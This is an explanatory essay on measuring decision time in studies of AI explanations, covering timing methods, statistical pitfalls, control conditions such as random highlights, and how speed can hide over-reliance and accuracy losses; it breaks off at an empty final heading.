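# Decision time as a measure of whether AI explanations help people, and the accuracy losses it can hide

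## Explanations, human decisions and the case for timing them

Decision time is how long a person takes to record a decision after a stated starting event, such as a case or an AI system's advice appearing on a screen. Researchers who study how people work with AI systems often measure it because any computer can log it without a questionnaire. Many interpret a shorter time as a sign that the system's explanation helped.

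Suppose a woman labels film reviews as positive or negative for an online shop. For each review, an AI system suggests a label and highlights the words that most influenced its suggestion. On one review, it suggests "negative" and highlights "tedious" and "a waste of the cast". She clicks "negative" after 12 seconds. Reviews of that length usually take her 20 seconds when she sees the suggestion without the highlights. We can't tell from the logged time alone why she was faster. The highlights may have helped her find the relevant words sooner, or they may have made the suggestion look so well founded that she stopped reading, in which case she would have missed a final paragraph that reversed the criticism.

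### Advice, explanations and two different tasks

Her job is a small example of human-in-the-loop decision making, in which an AI system produces an output for a case and a person makes the final decision. AI advice is the answer the system recommends, here "negative". An explanation is anything the person sees that accounts for that answer, and it comes in several kinds:

- Feature highlighting marks the parts of the case that counted most for the model, like the coloured words in the review. A bar chart can carry the same information, with a long bar next to "tedious".
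- Examples put similar cases beside the new one: three earlier reviews with much the same wording, all negative.
- Written reasons use sentences: "This flat suits you because each of your children can have a bedroom."

None of these is sure to save time, because reading an explanation also takes time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made a decision alone, then saw an AI suggestion and decided again. The second decision took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with text.

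People usually receive an AI's advice and its explanation together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the decision. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment that separated the two. Some participants worked without AI, some saw only its prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. Those who saw a prediction decided more accurately, with or without the explanation, and adding the explanation made no meaningful difference to their reaction times. Without the prediction-only group, a reader might well have credited the explanation with the whole gain in accuracy. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) proposes a stricter sequence, in which the person guesses, sees the prediction and reassesses, then sees the explanation and gives a final answer. Anyone who abandons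 a correct guess at the reassessment has followed the advice before seeing any explanation.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on what the person is trying to do, and the literature contains two tasks that are easy to confuse. In forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In the other task, people do the job itself, such as diagnosing a patient, and only the true answer counts. The correct responses to the two tasks differ whenever the model is wrong. For example, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, used a film-review classifier that labelled about seven in eight test reviews correctly. Someone who correctly predicted its label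 every time would score perfectly at forward simulation but mislabel about one review in eight.

When a person does the job itself, accuracy is the share of their decisions that are correct. People working with advice can lose accuracy by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). For example, two people might each label 100 reviews, choosing between two labels, with advice that is right on 80 of them. The first accepts 76 of the 80 correct suggestions and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong suggestion leaves only the correct label, so this person gets 76 + 5 = 81 reviews right. The second is more sceptical, accepting 70 of the correct suggestions and 9 of the wrong ones, and also gets 81 right (70 + 11). Each makes 19 errors, but over-reliance accounts for 15 of the first person's and 9 of the second's.

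People are poor at reporting how much they rely on AI. In the 2020 experiment, 135 participants who had seen AI predictions described how they made their decisions. Eighty mentioned using the data and said nothing about the AI, and only 16 said they mainly used, trusted or followed it. Yet their accuracy was strongly associated with the AI's accuracy. Such unreliable self-reports are a fair reason to prefer measures of behaviour, and decision time is one of the easiest to collect.

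### Saving time as a goal

Papers justify measuring decision time with two different claims, and sometimes shift from one to the other. The first is that saving time is valuable in itself. The second is that speed is evidence about the explanation, because people decide faster when an explanation directs them to what matters.

Saving time matters for decisions at a patient's bedside or in the running of a plant, where, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, nobody can spend an hour on an explanation. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility* bases much of the case for human-AI teams on time. It argues that experts with unlimited time will probably do as well alone as with an AI system, so the system's benefit is in helping them reach accurate decisions sooner. It therefore calls for studies that put experts under time limits. Speed is also a design target on very small screens. *Less or More* (2025),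 a study of explanations that users can take in at a glance, reports how long people took to select an AI recommendation. They were faster with structured explanations than with unstructured text, but slower with any explanation than with none.

Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or flats a person may like, has long kept speed apart from the quality of the decision. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that an explanation can serve:

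| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Make clear how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let users point out the system's mistakes |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system |
| Effectiveness | Lead users to good decisions |
| Persuasiveness | Win users over to trying or buying the item |
| Efficiency | Shorten the time users need to decide |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use |

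Tintarev (2023) still presented the same seven aims in an inaugural lecture. The list separates efficiency from effectiveness, and Tintarev and Masthoff warn that improving an explanation on one aim may damage it on another. For example, an explanation that covers many features of a camera slows the buyer down, while a short one may leave out the feature that this buyer cares about. They therefore ask researchers to state which aim they are testing and to choose a measure that fits it. They criticize the developers of a restaurant recommender for counting how often users found the first suggestion acceptable. Tintarev and Masthoff argue that measures like this show how fast a user can decide but not how good the decision is.

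*Concentrating on the Impact* (Lubos, Tran and colleagues, 2023) measured the efficiency of "consequence-based" explanations by time alone. These explanations tell users what a choice will do for them, for example that a recipe's calories and fat "will support you in losing weight". The study compared two wordings, one that named benefits ("motivating") and one that named harms avoided ("avoiding"), with ordinary explanations that described the item's content. It had 114 participants, 63 choosing a recipe and 51 an apartment. Each saw an explanation with no other information about the item and rated how likely they were to choose it. Efficiency was the time this took.

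| Mean time to decide, in seconds | Motivating | Avoiding | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 130.5 | 138.8 | 147.5 |
| Apartments | 132.9 | 125.7 | 173.1 |
| All | 131.6 | 133.0 | 159.3 |

Lubos and colleagues conclude that consequence-based explanations make decisions more efficient. Average decision times were generally shorter with these explanations, even though they were longer to read, so shorter text cannot be the reason. But the statistical evidence is weak. Only the motivating wording led to significantly faster decisions than the alternatives, and only for recipes. The gap for apartments was much larger, at 47 seconds between the avoiding and content-based wordings, but it was not significant in a group of 51 people.

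The same study measured effectiveness separately. Participants later rated the same item again from its full description, unaware that they had seen it before, and the researchers subtracted this rating from the earlier one. A result near zero means that the explanation gave a fair picture, and a positive one means that it oversold the item. For recipes, the motivating wording had the shortest decision time and the score closest to zero, 0.1 against −0.6 for the content-based text. For apartments, participants decided 40 seconds faster on average with the motivating wording than with the content-based text, but it oversold slightly more, 0.4 against 0.2 on a five-point scale. These differences are small and come from a small study, and even larger ones would not settle much, because no recipe or apartment was the correct answer. Still, nobody could have worked out the effectiveness scores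 from the decision times. The paper's discussion of decision times itself mixes up the two aims at one point by referring to an "effect on effectiveness".

When people are asked whether an explanation saved them time, their answers may reflect how much they liked it overall, which is a reason to time them instead. In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020), crowd workers recommended films to strangers and wrote explanations, each with one of the seven aims in mind, and the recipients rated the explanations on all seven. Ratings for efficiency and effectiveness were particularly strongly correlated. That might mean that the two aims seldom conflict in practice, but it seems at least as likely that recipients could not tell them apart, since about half had not seen the film and could not know whether the explanation had led them to a good choice. When recipients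 judged one film at a time, explanations written to allow a quick decision scored 2.98 out of 4 for helping them decide faster, compared with 3.20 for explanations written for transparency. With about 30 people in each group the difference could be chance, but the explanations written for speed showed no visible advantage on it.

### Speed as evidence

The argument for treating faster decisions as evidence that an explanation helps starts from informative features, the parts of a case that help to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. Finding these features takes time, so an explanation that marks them lets the person decide sooner. This is plausible, but a fast decision shows that the explanation marked the right features only if nothing else made the person faster. People can also speed up by settling for less evidence, which leads to more errors. This tendency is known as the speed-accuracy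 trade-off.

The idea looked safer in the studies that brought timing into interpretability research, the field that tries to make models understandable to people. Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), gave people problems to solve with a model written out as a table, a tree or a set of rules. They recorded accuracy, response time and people's confidence in their answers, and tables did significantly better on all three. In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec gave students rules from an interpretability method and, according to Schmidt and Biessmann's summary, measured how well and how fast the students could replicate the model's predictions. *An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation* places both among the many user studies meant to show that one form of explanation is better than another.

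In both studies, people were working out what a model would output, and the table or the rules contained everything they needed. A quick and correct response is therefore fairly direct evidence that the format is easy to read. The woman with the film reviews, however, has to find her answer in the review itself, and the highlights only mark parts of it. She may be quick because the highlights mark the useful parts, or because she has stopped checking what they mark.

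Schmidt and Biessmann turned the practice into a principle: "Faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding." They had crowd workers sort book descriptions and film reviews, with or without an explanation of what the model would have predicted, and combined the workers' speed and agreement with the model in one score, the information transfer rate. "Accurate" here means in agreement with the model, so a study that reports only faster decisions tests only half of the principle. They also saw that people can agree with the model too much. In measuring trust, they treat people who take longer over a wrong prediction as suitably sceptical. They therefore count a long decision time against the explanation in one part of their paper and in the person's favour in another, depending on whether the model was right.

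Timing remains common in medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists several studies that recorded completion time or decision time. One study timed how long participants took to agree or disagree with the system, and stated that completion time "does not measure performance".

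## What the clock records

When a person decides with an AI system, the recorded time covers reading the case, reading the explanation, weighing the evidence and entering the answer. These activities overlap, since most people start to form an opinion before they finish reading. If the log holds only the total time, researchers can't tell how long each activity took.

Suppose the woman with the film reviews now gets a written reason with each suggestion instead of highlights. Her average times might be:

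| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the review | 11 s | 7 s |
| Reading the reason | – | 6 s |
| Weighing the evidence | 7 s | 5 s |
| Entering the label | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 20 s | 20 s |

The reviewer now spends four seconds less on the review itself, but the total times don't show this. A researcher with only the totals would conclude that the written reason made no difference.

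Eye-tracking can show some of what total decision time leaves out. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI display. With the display, they first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image. Timing alone would have shown only the slowdown. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared AI advice on nurses' shift plans with and without explanations. With explanations, the median share of looking time spent on the advice area rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and people looked less at the shift plan. The paper suggests that they had less need to check the plan by eye, but they may have checked it less even though they needed to just as much.

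A simpler method is to show the case first, then the explanation, and time each. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* used this method with two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked. Both averaged 17 seconds on one type of explanation and more than 30 on another.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Researchers start the clock at different events, and the choice decides which of the four activities they count.

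| The clock starts when | What the time leaves out |
|---|---|
| The case appears | Nothing, but the parts are mixed together |
| The AI's advice appears | Any reading of the case before the advice |
| A streamed explanation is complete | Reading and thinking while the text was appearing |
| The person can give a second answer, after an unaided first one | Reading the case and forming a first opinion |

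The first rule is suited to testing whether the whole job gets faster. The second gives the same result if the case and the advice appear together. But if the case comes first, someone who has already made up their mind can answer at once, and the recorded time will be very short even if they spent a minute reading the case.

Streamed text, which appears word by word, makes decision times harder to compare. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) started the clock when the AI's prediction appeared for people who saw no explanation, but only after the last word of the explanation for people who saw one. Their software paused for a quarter of a second at about one word in four, so a 100-word explanation would take roughly six seconds to appear. People could read the explanation and the case during those seconds, which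 their recorded times omit.

Timing only a second decision leaves out even more. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to choose a diagnosis for a patient described in a short text, played them a spoken AI recommendation, and asked them to choose again. Timing started when the answer options reappeared. By then people had read the case, chosen once and heard the advice, so the average times are very short, at 2.7 seconds when the AI had agreed with them and 6.0 seconds when it had contradicted them.

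*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* also timed a second decision, but with the explanation on the screen, so the time included reading it. This method measures how long people take to reconsider. It is poorly suited to detecting the time explanations are supposed to save, because each person has already searched the case for informative features without help. The explanation can do little except add reading time, which helps explain why text slowed the second decision so much in that experiment. Participants also took only 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first choice, so the average time depends on how often the AI agrees with people as well as on the explanation.

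The stopping event can distort a comparison too. Clicking one of two buttons is quicker than ticking several boxes and pressing "submit", and a confidence question adds seconds if it comes before the clock stops. Comparing seconds across studies makes little sense when they measure time in such different ways. Besides the study that timed agreement or disagreement with the system, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists one that timed individual questions as well as the whole set, and another that asked users whether the AI had sped up or slowed down their work.

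### Making explanations harder on purpose

Two sets of experiments from a group at Harvard and Google used the most inclusive clock, from the task appearing to the participant pressing "submit". Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online, 100 for each of six experiments. Participants read about an alien's circumstances, a set of if-then rules for what the alien likes to eat, and a recommended meal. They had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In a parallel version the aliens had symptoms and the recommendation was a medicine. Using aliens kept people from relying on what they already knew about food or illness. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, so that they could vary particular kinds of complexity:

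- Length: 2, 6 or 10 lines of rules, with 2 or 5 items in the outcome of a line.
- New concepts: between one and five intermediate ideas, for example that "windy" means the alien is coughing or checking the news. The rules either named the concept and then used the name, or spelled the condition out wherever it applied.
- Repetition: the same condition appeared between one and five times in the rules.

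Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people for a similar design and added two tasks, as reported in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* and *An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation*. Participants worked out a recommendation themselves in one task and decided whether altering one circumstance would alter the answer in the other. This last task was usually the slowest and had the lowest accuracy. The table gives the estimated seconds that each change added to a response.

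| Change to the rules | Narayanan, recipes | Narayanan, medicine | Lage, recipes | Lage, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in an outcome | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Most of the estimates for repetition and for outcome items were not statistically significant. New concepts clearly slowed people in all four columns. Naming a concept also slowed them, perhaps because it gave them an extra line to find, although the researchers had expected it to save time.

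Accuracy changed much less. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of the 600 in the first study and 367 of the 900 in the second. Careful people given harder rules take longer but still answer correctly, so the difficulty showed up in their response times. In pilot studies, when the researchers asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit, accuracy fell sharply, because people would rather answer as time ran out than risk not answering. The instructions can therefore determine whether a hard explanation produces longer times or more wrong answers.

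In the medicine version of the 2018 study, extra lines and extra concepts both slowed people down, but accuracy fell with extra lines and rose with extra concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people concentrate.

Both papers show response times for correct answers only. Neither gives a reason, but a likely one is that a wrong answer may come from a guess or a misread rule, in which case its time is a poor measure of how hard the rules were to follow. The filter does little harm while accuracy stays level. It is riskier in studies of AI advice, because it removes the fast decisions that should worry researchers, such as when someone accepts wrong advice after three seconds.

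### From raw times to a result

Decision times are skewed because they can't fall below zero but can run to several minutes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, the second decision took 13.2 seconds on average, but half of these decisions took less than 5.9 seconds (the median). A few very long times can shift an average. The longest decision in the self-diagnosis experiment took 172 seconds. Each of that experiment's two averages covers 324 decisions, so this one decision raised one of them by about half a second.

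The median resists extreme values, but it can hide a real effect. Suppose a person takes 6 seconds on each of ten decisions, and adding explanations makes them stop and think for 30 seconds each on two of the ten. The median is still 6 seconds, while the mean rises to 10.8. If the AI was wrong in those two cases, the median does not show the explanations' main benefit.

Another common remedy is to analyse the logarithm of each time, which reduces the influence of long times and compares conditions by ratio. The choice of method affects the size of the result. In the raw averages of Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, decisions took 2.2 times as long after the AI contradicted people as after it agreed with them. Their main model, which allows for skewed times without transforming them, gives a ratio of 1.82, and their model of log times implies about 1.65. All three estimates show that contradiction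 slowed people down.

Taking logarithms of decision times can also create a pattern that is absent from the times in seconds. Suppose an explanation adds 5 seconds to every decision, so easy cases go from 10 to 15 seconds and hard cases from 20 to 25. The increase is 50% for easy cases and 25% for hard ones, so an analysis of log times would suggest that the explanation slows people more on easy cases. Lo and Andrews (2015) warn of this problem in *To transform or not to transform*. They cite research on word recognition in which two factors had additive effects on raw times but appeared to interact after the times were transformed. They recommend models that can handle skewed times without transforming them.

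Recorded times include interruptions, such as answering the door, so researchers set cut-offs, which vary considerably. Lage and colleagues dropped six people who took more than five minutes on one question, whereas Narayanan and colleagues allowed ten minutes and dropped one person. Marusich and colleagues removed any trial more than three standard deviations above the person's own average, 2.3% of the total. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, removed times that fell outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the range of that half. It found that highlights and written reasons each added time, but that showing both added less than the sum of their separate effects. If the cut-off was the same for all conditions, it may have contributed to this result, because people who read both explanations were the most likely to exceed it.

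According to *Estimating the proportions and latencies of reaction time outliers*, genuine and spurious times overlap, so any cut-off will discard some real decisions, keep some interruptions, or both. The overlap is probably worse in AI-assisted work than in the simple word tasks of that study, since a minute without a response may mean that someone is checking the advice properly.

This freedom also makes false findings more likely. In *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, Vankov (2023) looked at how 35 papers in a single journal handled outliers when measuring the Stroop effect, the delay in naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The papers used 25 different methods, all without justification. Vankov then simulated experiments in which no real difference existed. Trying three methods and keeping whichever gave a significant result doubled the rate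 of false positives, and trying six tripled it. Adding participants did not solve the problem.

An analysis of decision times has to account for each person's usual speed, because fifteen decisions by a slow reader are not fifteen independent pieces of evidence that an explanation slows people down. Narayanan, Lage and colleagues subtracted each person's average time from that person's responses, which works when everyone sees every version of the explanation. If each person sees only one version, the subtraction also removes the difference between versions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* showed each person only one version, and used a statistical model that estimates a separate baseline for each person and each case. Differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the model's other factors left unexplained, and differences between cases for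 about 1%.

People also get faster with practice. If everyone does ten cases without explanations and then ten with them, and the average falls from 20 seconds to 17, the explanations may have contributed nothing. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the questions for each participant. Lage and colleagues shuffled the explanation conditions but kept the three tasks in a fixed order within each block, with the question about a changed circumstance always last. Practice can't explain why that task was slow, because it should have made the last task faster, but fatigue might have contributed.

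### What a study has to state

Even basic definitions are often missing. *How pre-processing decisions affect the reliability and validity of the approach–avoidance task* reviewed 163 experiments with one psychological test and found that 69 did not report how they defined response time. The others variously measured the time until a movement began, the movement itself, or the time until it was complete. Studies of AI explanations have more to define, because the case, the advice and the explanation may each appear at a different moment. Readers need to know:

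- which event started the clock and which stopped it, in every condition, and what the person could already see or hear by then;
- whether the time includes streamed text, audio and confidence ratings;
- what the researchers told people about speed and accuracy, whether there was a time limit, and whether faster work meant better hourly pay;
- which trials the researchers removed, how many from each condition, and whether they chose the rule before seeing the results;
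- whether the times cover all answers or only correct ones, with accuracy for the same trials;
- both the mean and the median in seconds, along with any model of transformed times;
- how many decisions each person made, which conditions each person saw, and in what order.

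## Does a faster decision show that the explanation pointed to the informative features?

The woman with the film reviews takes 12 seconds with highlights and 20 without. A researcher might conclude that the highlights pointed her to the informative words. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The highlights changed what she paid attention to.
2. The words they marked were informative about the correct label.
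3. She decided sooner because she had less searching to do.
4. Nothing else made her faster.

Any of the four could be false and the log would still read 12 seconds.

### Four cases with the same recorded time

She may not read the highlights at all. After fifty reviews she might look only at the suggested label, and the coloured words might only reassure her that the label has some basis. Researchers can overlook this possibility. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes its own "unwritten assumption" that participants would look at every explanation with equal care, and does not settle when people look at explanations or which parts they use.

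The highlights may mark words that affect the model's prediction but aren't evidence of the correct label. Suppose most negative reviews in the classifier's training data came from one website, where every review begins with "Verdict". The classifier may learn to rely on that word, and an accurate explanation of its prediction will then highlight it. The woman spots the word at once, takes it as support for the label and clicks.

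A person's sense that the highlights are helpful would not establish whether they point to the informative features. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 40 people to explain answers to questions about a text. The passages they marked overlapped little with those highlighted by machine methods. In a second study, 136 participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but scores did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. The average score was highest with the machine highlights that participants had rated worst. The AI in this study was right only half the time, so participants benefited from distrusting it.

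Highlights can also reveal the AI's answer. If the software colours words green when they favour "positive" and red when they favour "negative", a participant can tell the label from a mostly red review without reading it. She decides faster because she has stopped searching for informative words, so her speed doesn't show that the highlights made the search easier. This is a particular problem for experiments that hide the label to test the explanation alone.

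Finally, she may have lost interest. If the highlights appear in the second half of a long shift, she may click quickly because she wants to go home. She may also require less evidence before she clicks, for reasons unrelated to which words the software marked.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

The argument from speed is most convincing when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If an AI system reports only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the route, the person only has to see whether the route crosses a wall.

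Suppose solving a maze takes 60 seconds, following a drawn route takes 10, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who follows every route, and solves the maze only when the route crosses a wall, spends 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds on average. If this person solves 83.5% of mazes correctly alone, the combined accuracy is 80% + 20% × 83.5% = 96.7%. The person is then faster with the AI than without it, and more accurate than either would be alone.

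More generally, let *c* be the time to check an answer, *s* the time to solve the problem and *p* the AI's accuracy. Checking first takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*s* on average, which is less than *s* when *c* < *ps*. In the maze example, checking saves time if it takes less than 48 seconds.

The times are invented, but both accuracies come from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 731 people, across five studies, which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong on about one maze in five, and any route it gave to a wrong exit went through a wall. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, so they varied both.

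| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether a drawn route came with the suggestion | The route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340, half from study 1 | A drawn route or written directions ("left, up, right") | Less over-reliance with the drawn route |
| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How visible the AI's error was | No over-reliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
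| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of explanation, with a choice between more pay and an explanation | People gave up more pay for routes in larger mazes, and more for drawn routes than for written ones |

In the largest mazes, the drawn route also raised accuracy, which is good evidence that an explanation can help people catch an AI's mistakes. The written directions described a route just as fully as the drawn line did, yet people who got them relied on wrong suggestions as much as people who got no explanation. So an explanation can contain the right information and still take too much work to use. The bonus result also matters for the premise that nothing else changed, because it shows that pay alone can change how carefully people check.

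There is less evidence on speed. Fok and Weld credit the maze experiments with showing that such explanations speed up checking, but Vasconcelos and colleagues do not list decision time among their outcomes. Their closest measure is the pay that people gave up in study 5, which suggests that the drawn routes saved effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues also warn that their task was low-stakes, that some participants found it fun and that their explanations were perfect. A drawn route shows every step to the exit, while the highlights in most AI tools mark only the parts of a case that influenced the model most.

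Fok and Weld generalize from the maze to a theory that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people and AI together outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable, and the results were already known, so the table is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

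They expect little benefit in tasks such as classifying film reviews. Their example is a review whose highlighted phrases praise the special effects and the theme, but which ends by calling the film terrible. To check the label "positive", a person has to read the rest of the review, which takes about as much work as classifying it unaided. In the notation above, *c* is nearly as large as *s*. Highlighting works well for a question such as where Einstein was born, if it marks the sentence with the answer in a trusted source.

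Fok and Weld state several limits of their theory. Verification can work in only one direction. For example, a route that goes through a wall fails, but another route may exist. The AI may also be right for a bad reason. Someone who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer, and even if they don't reject it, they have to solve the problem from scratch, which saves no time. Some outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, also depend partly on things that aren't in the file.

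### Random highlights and other controls

In tasks other than mazes, researchers can mark words at random to test whether it matters which words an explanation marks. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, did this with hotel reviews, half genuine and half written by crowd workers paid to invent them. A simple classifier told the two apart with 87% accuracy, while people without help did no better than chance, at 51.1%.

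Each of nine groups of 80 crowd workers judged 20 reviews with a different kind of help. The real highlights marked the ten words with the most weight in the classifier, using darker blue for more weight. The colour did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", so it did not give away the classifier's answer. The random highlights marked ten words chosen regardless of weight.

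| Help shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and real highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People followed the label on 78.7% of reviews with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones, both significantly more than with the label alone. The choice of words therefore made some difference, but so did highlighting any words at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and estimated the gain in accuracy over the label alone at 10 percentage points for real highlights (confidence interval 7 to 13) and 7 points for random ones (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, and the gain with random highlights suggests that the informative words don't account for all 10 points.

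Random highlights could raise accuracy because the classifier was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people follow its labels more often would raise their accuracy, even if they ignored the marked words. In the published figures, people with real highlights followed 78.7% of the labels and got 72.5% of the reviews right. This implies that they followed roughly 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones, so the highlights did little to help them tell the two apart.

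Lai and Tan did not report how long people took over each review. Suppose a timed version of their experiment found that people took 20 seconds with the label alone, 14 with random highlights and 12 with real ones. Six of the eight seconds saved would not depend on which words were marked. The label-only group is also needed because random highlights may distract people. If people took 20 seconds with the label alone, 24 with random highlights and 20 with real ones, real highlights would be faster than random ones but would save no time compared with the label alone.

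For written explanations, the equivalent test is to show a text from another case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this in a task that involved judging the size of a model's errors. Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with a mismatched one, and none of the differences was significant. Average confidence was slightly higher with either text than with none. The experiment can't rule out a worthwhile benefit from the right text, because its estimated effect on the odds of a correct answer ranged from a fall of about a third to more than a doubling. Uninformative text can also increase reliance, as in an earlier study described in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), where empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

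Another control is to show the explanation without the advice. When Lai and Tan highlighted words but hid the predicted label, accuracy rose only slightly. Even that gain may have depended on three practice reviews with the answers revealed. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were common in a deceptive practice review and looked for the same pattern afterwards. The classifier's accuracy shows that the highlighted words were informative, but most people did not know what to conclude from them. Film reviews are easier because people already know that a word like "tedious" suggests a negative review.

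None of these controls shows where people looked, but eye-tracking can. The most useful comparison is between informative words that the software marked, informative words that it missed and uninformative words that it marked. If the highlights work as claimed, people should look at the marked informative words sooner and spend less time on the rest of the review. One change can happen without the other, as with the radiologists who looked at the lesion sooner but spent longer on the X-ray. Even with eye-tracking, people may look at a word without using it. They may also look more carefully because they know that a camera is following their eyes, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* asks whether researchers could measure attention without participants noticing.

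### Information in the explanation and gains for the person

If real highlights do no better than random ones, the marked words may have been uninformative, or people may already have had the information those words provided. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose separating these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal reader who knows how often each kind of evidence occurs with each answer and always chooses the more likely answer.

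Their starting point is that software computes an explanation from the case and the model's output. The explanation can't contain anything about the truth that those two don't already contain. If *R* is the ideal reader's expected score, *X* the case, *Ŷ* the AI's answer and *Z* the explanation, then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

In other words, highlights are useless to a perfect reader of the whole review. They can help only someone who doesn't get everything out of the review unaided, as most people don't. The framework then defines three values:

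- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the case. Suppose half of all film reviews are negative, so that guessing is right 50% of the time, and the ideal reader of the full text is right 90% of the time. The theoretic value is 40 points.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own decisions leave unused. If the woman is right on 80% of reviews without highlights, 10 points remain.
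- The behavioural value is what people actually gain when they get the explanation. If she is right 81% of the time with highlights, it is 1 point.

We can split each of the first two values to show how much the explanation contributes by itself. If the ideal reader would be right 70% of the time from the highlighted words alone, the highlights account for 20 of the 40 points. But suppose the ideal reader, given the woman's answers, would improve only from 80% to 82% by also seeing the highlighted words. Then she already uses nearly all of the information in the highlights.

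Guo and colleagues found a pattern like this when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on whether reviews of books and beer were positive. One type of highlighting carried about half of the available information in the book reviews, but most of the explanations added almost nothing that people were not already using, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. In the hotel reviews, by contrast, people who saw only the label had captured about a fifth of the available gain, and the real highlights carried 40–50% of it. The woman's job is much closer to the book reviews, so if highlights make her faster, they probably do so without giving her new information.

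These values do not measure time, because the score depends only on the decision and the truth. Highlights that saved the woman eight seconds a review without changing any of her answers would have a behavioural value of zero. The estimates are also approximate, because Guo and colleagues had to group similar reviews to stop the ideal reader from memorising each one, and had to recreate Lai and Tan's explanations, which the dataset did not include.

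Guo and colleagues also dispute Fok and Weld's theory. They argue that an explanation can help without letting anyone verify the answer, for example by showing that the model is unreliable, so that people rely on their own knowledge. Accuracy rose with Lai and Tan's highlights, which is consistent with this argument because nobody could verify an answer from ten blue words. But Fok and Weld ask whether people and AI together outperform either alone, and none of Lai and Tan's groups came near the classifier's 87%. An unverifiable explanation may well improve people's accuracy, but the evidence that it helps them outperform the AI is much weaker.

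### Taking highlighted features at face value

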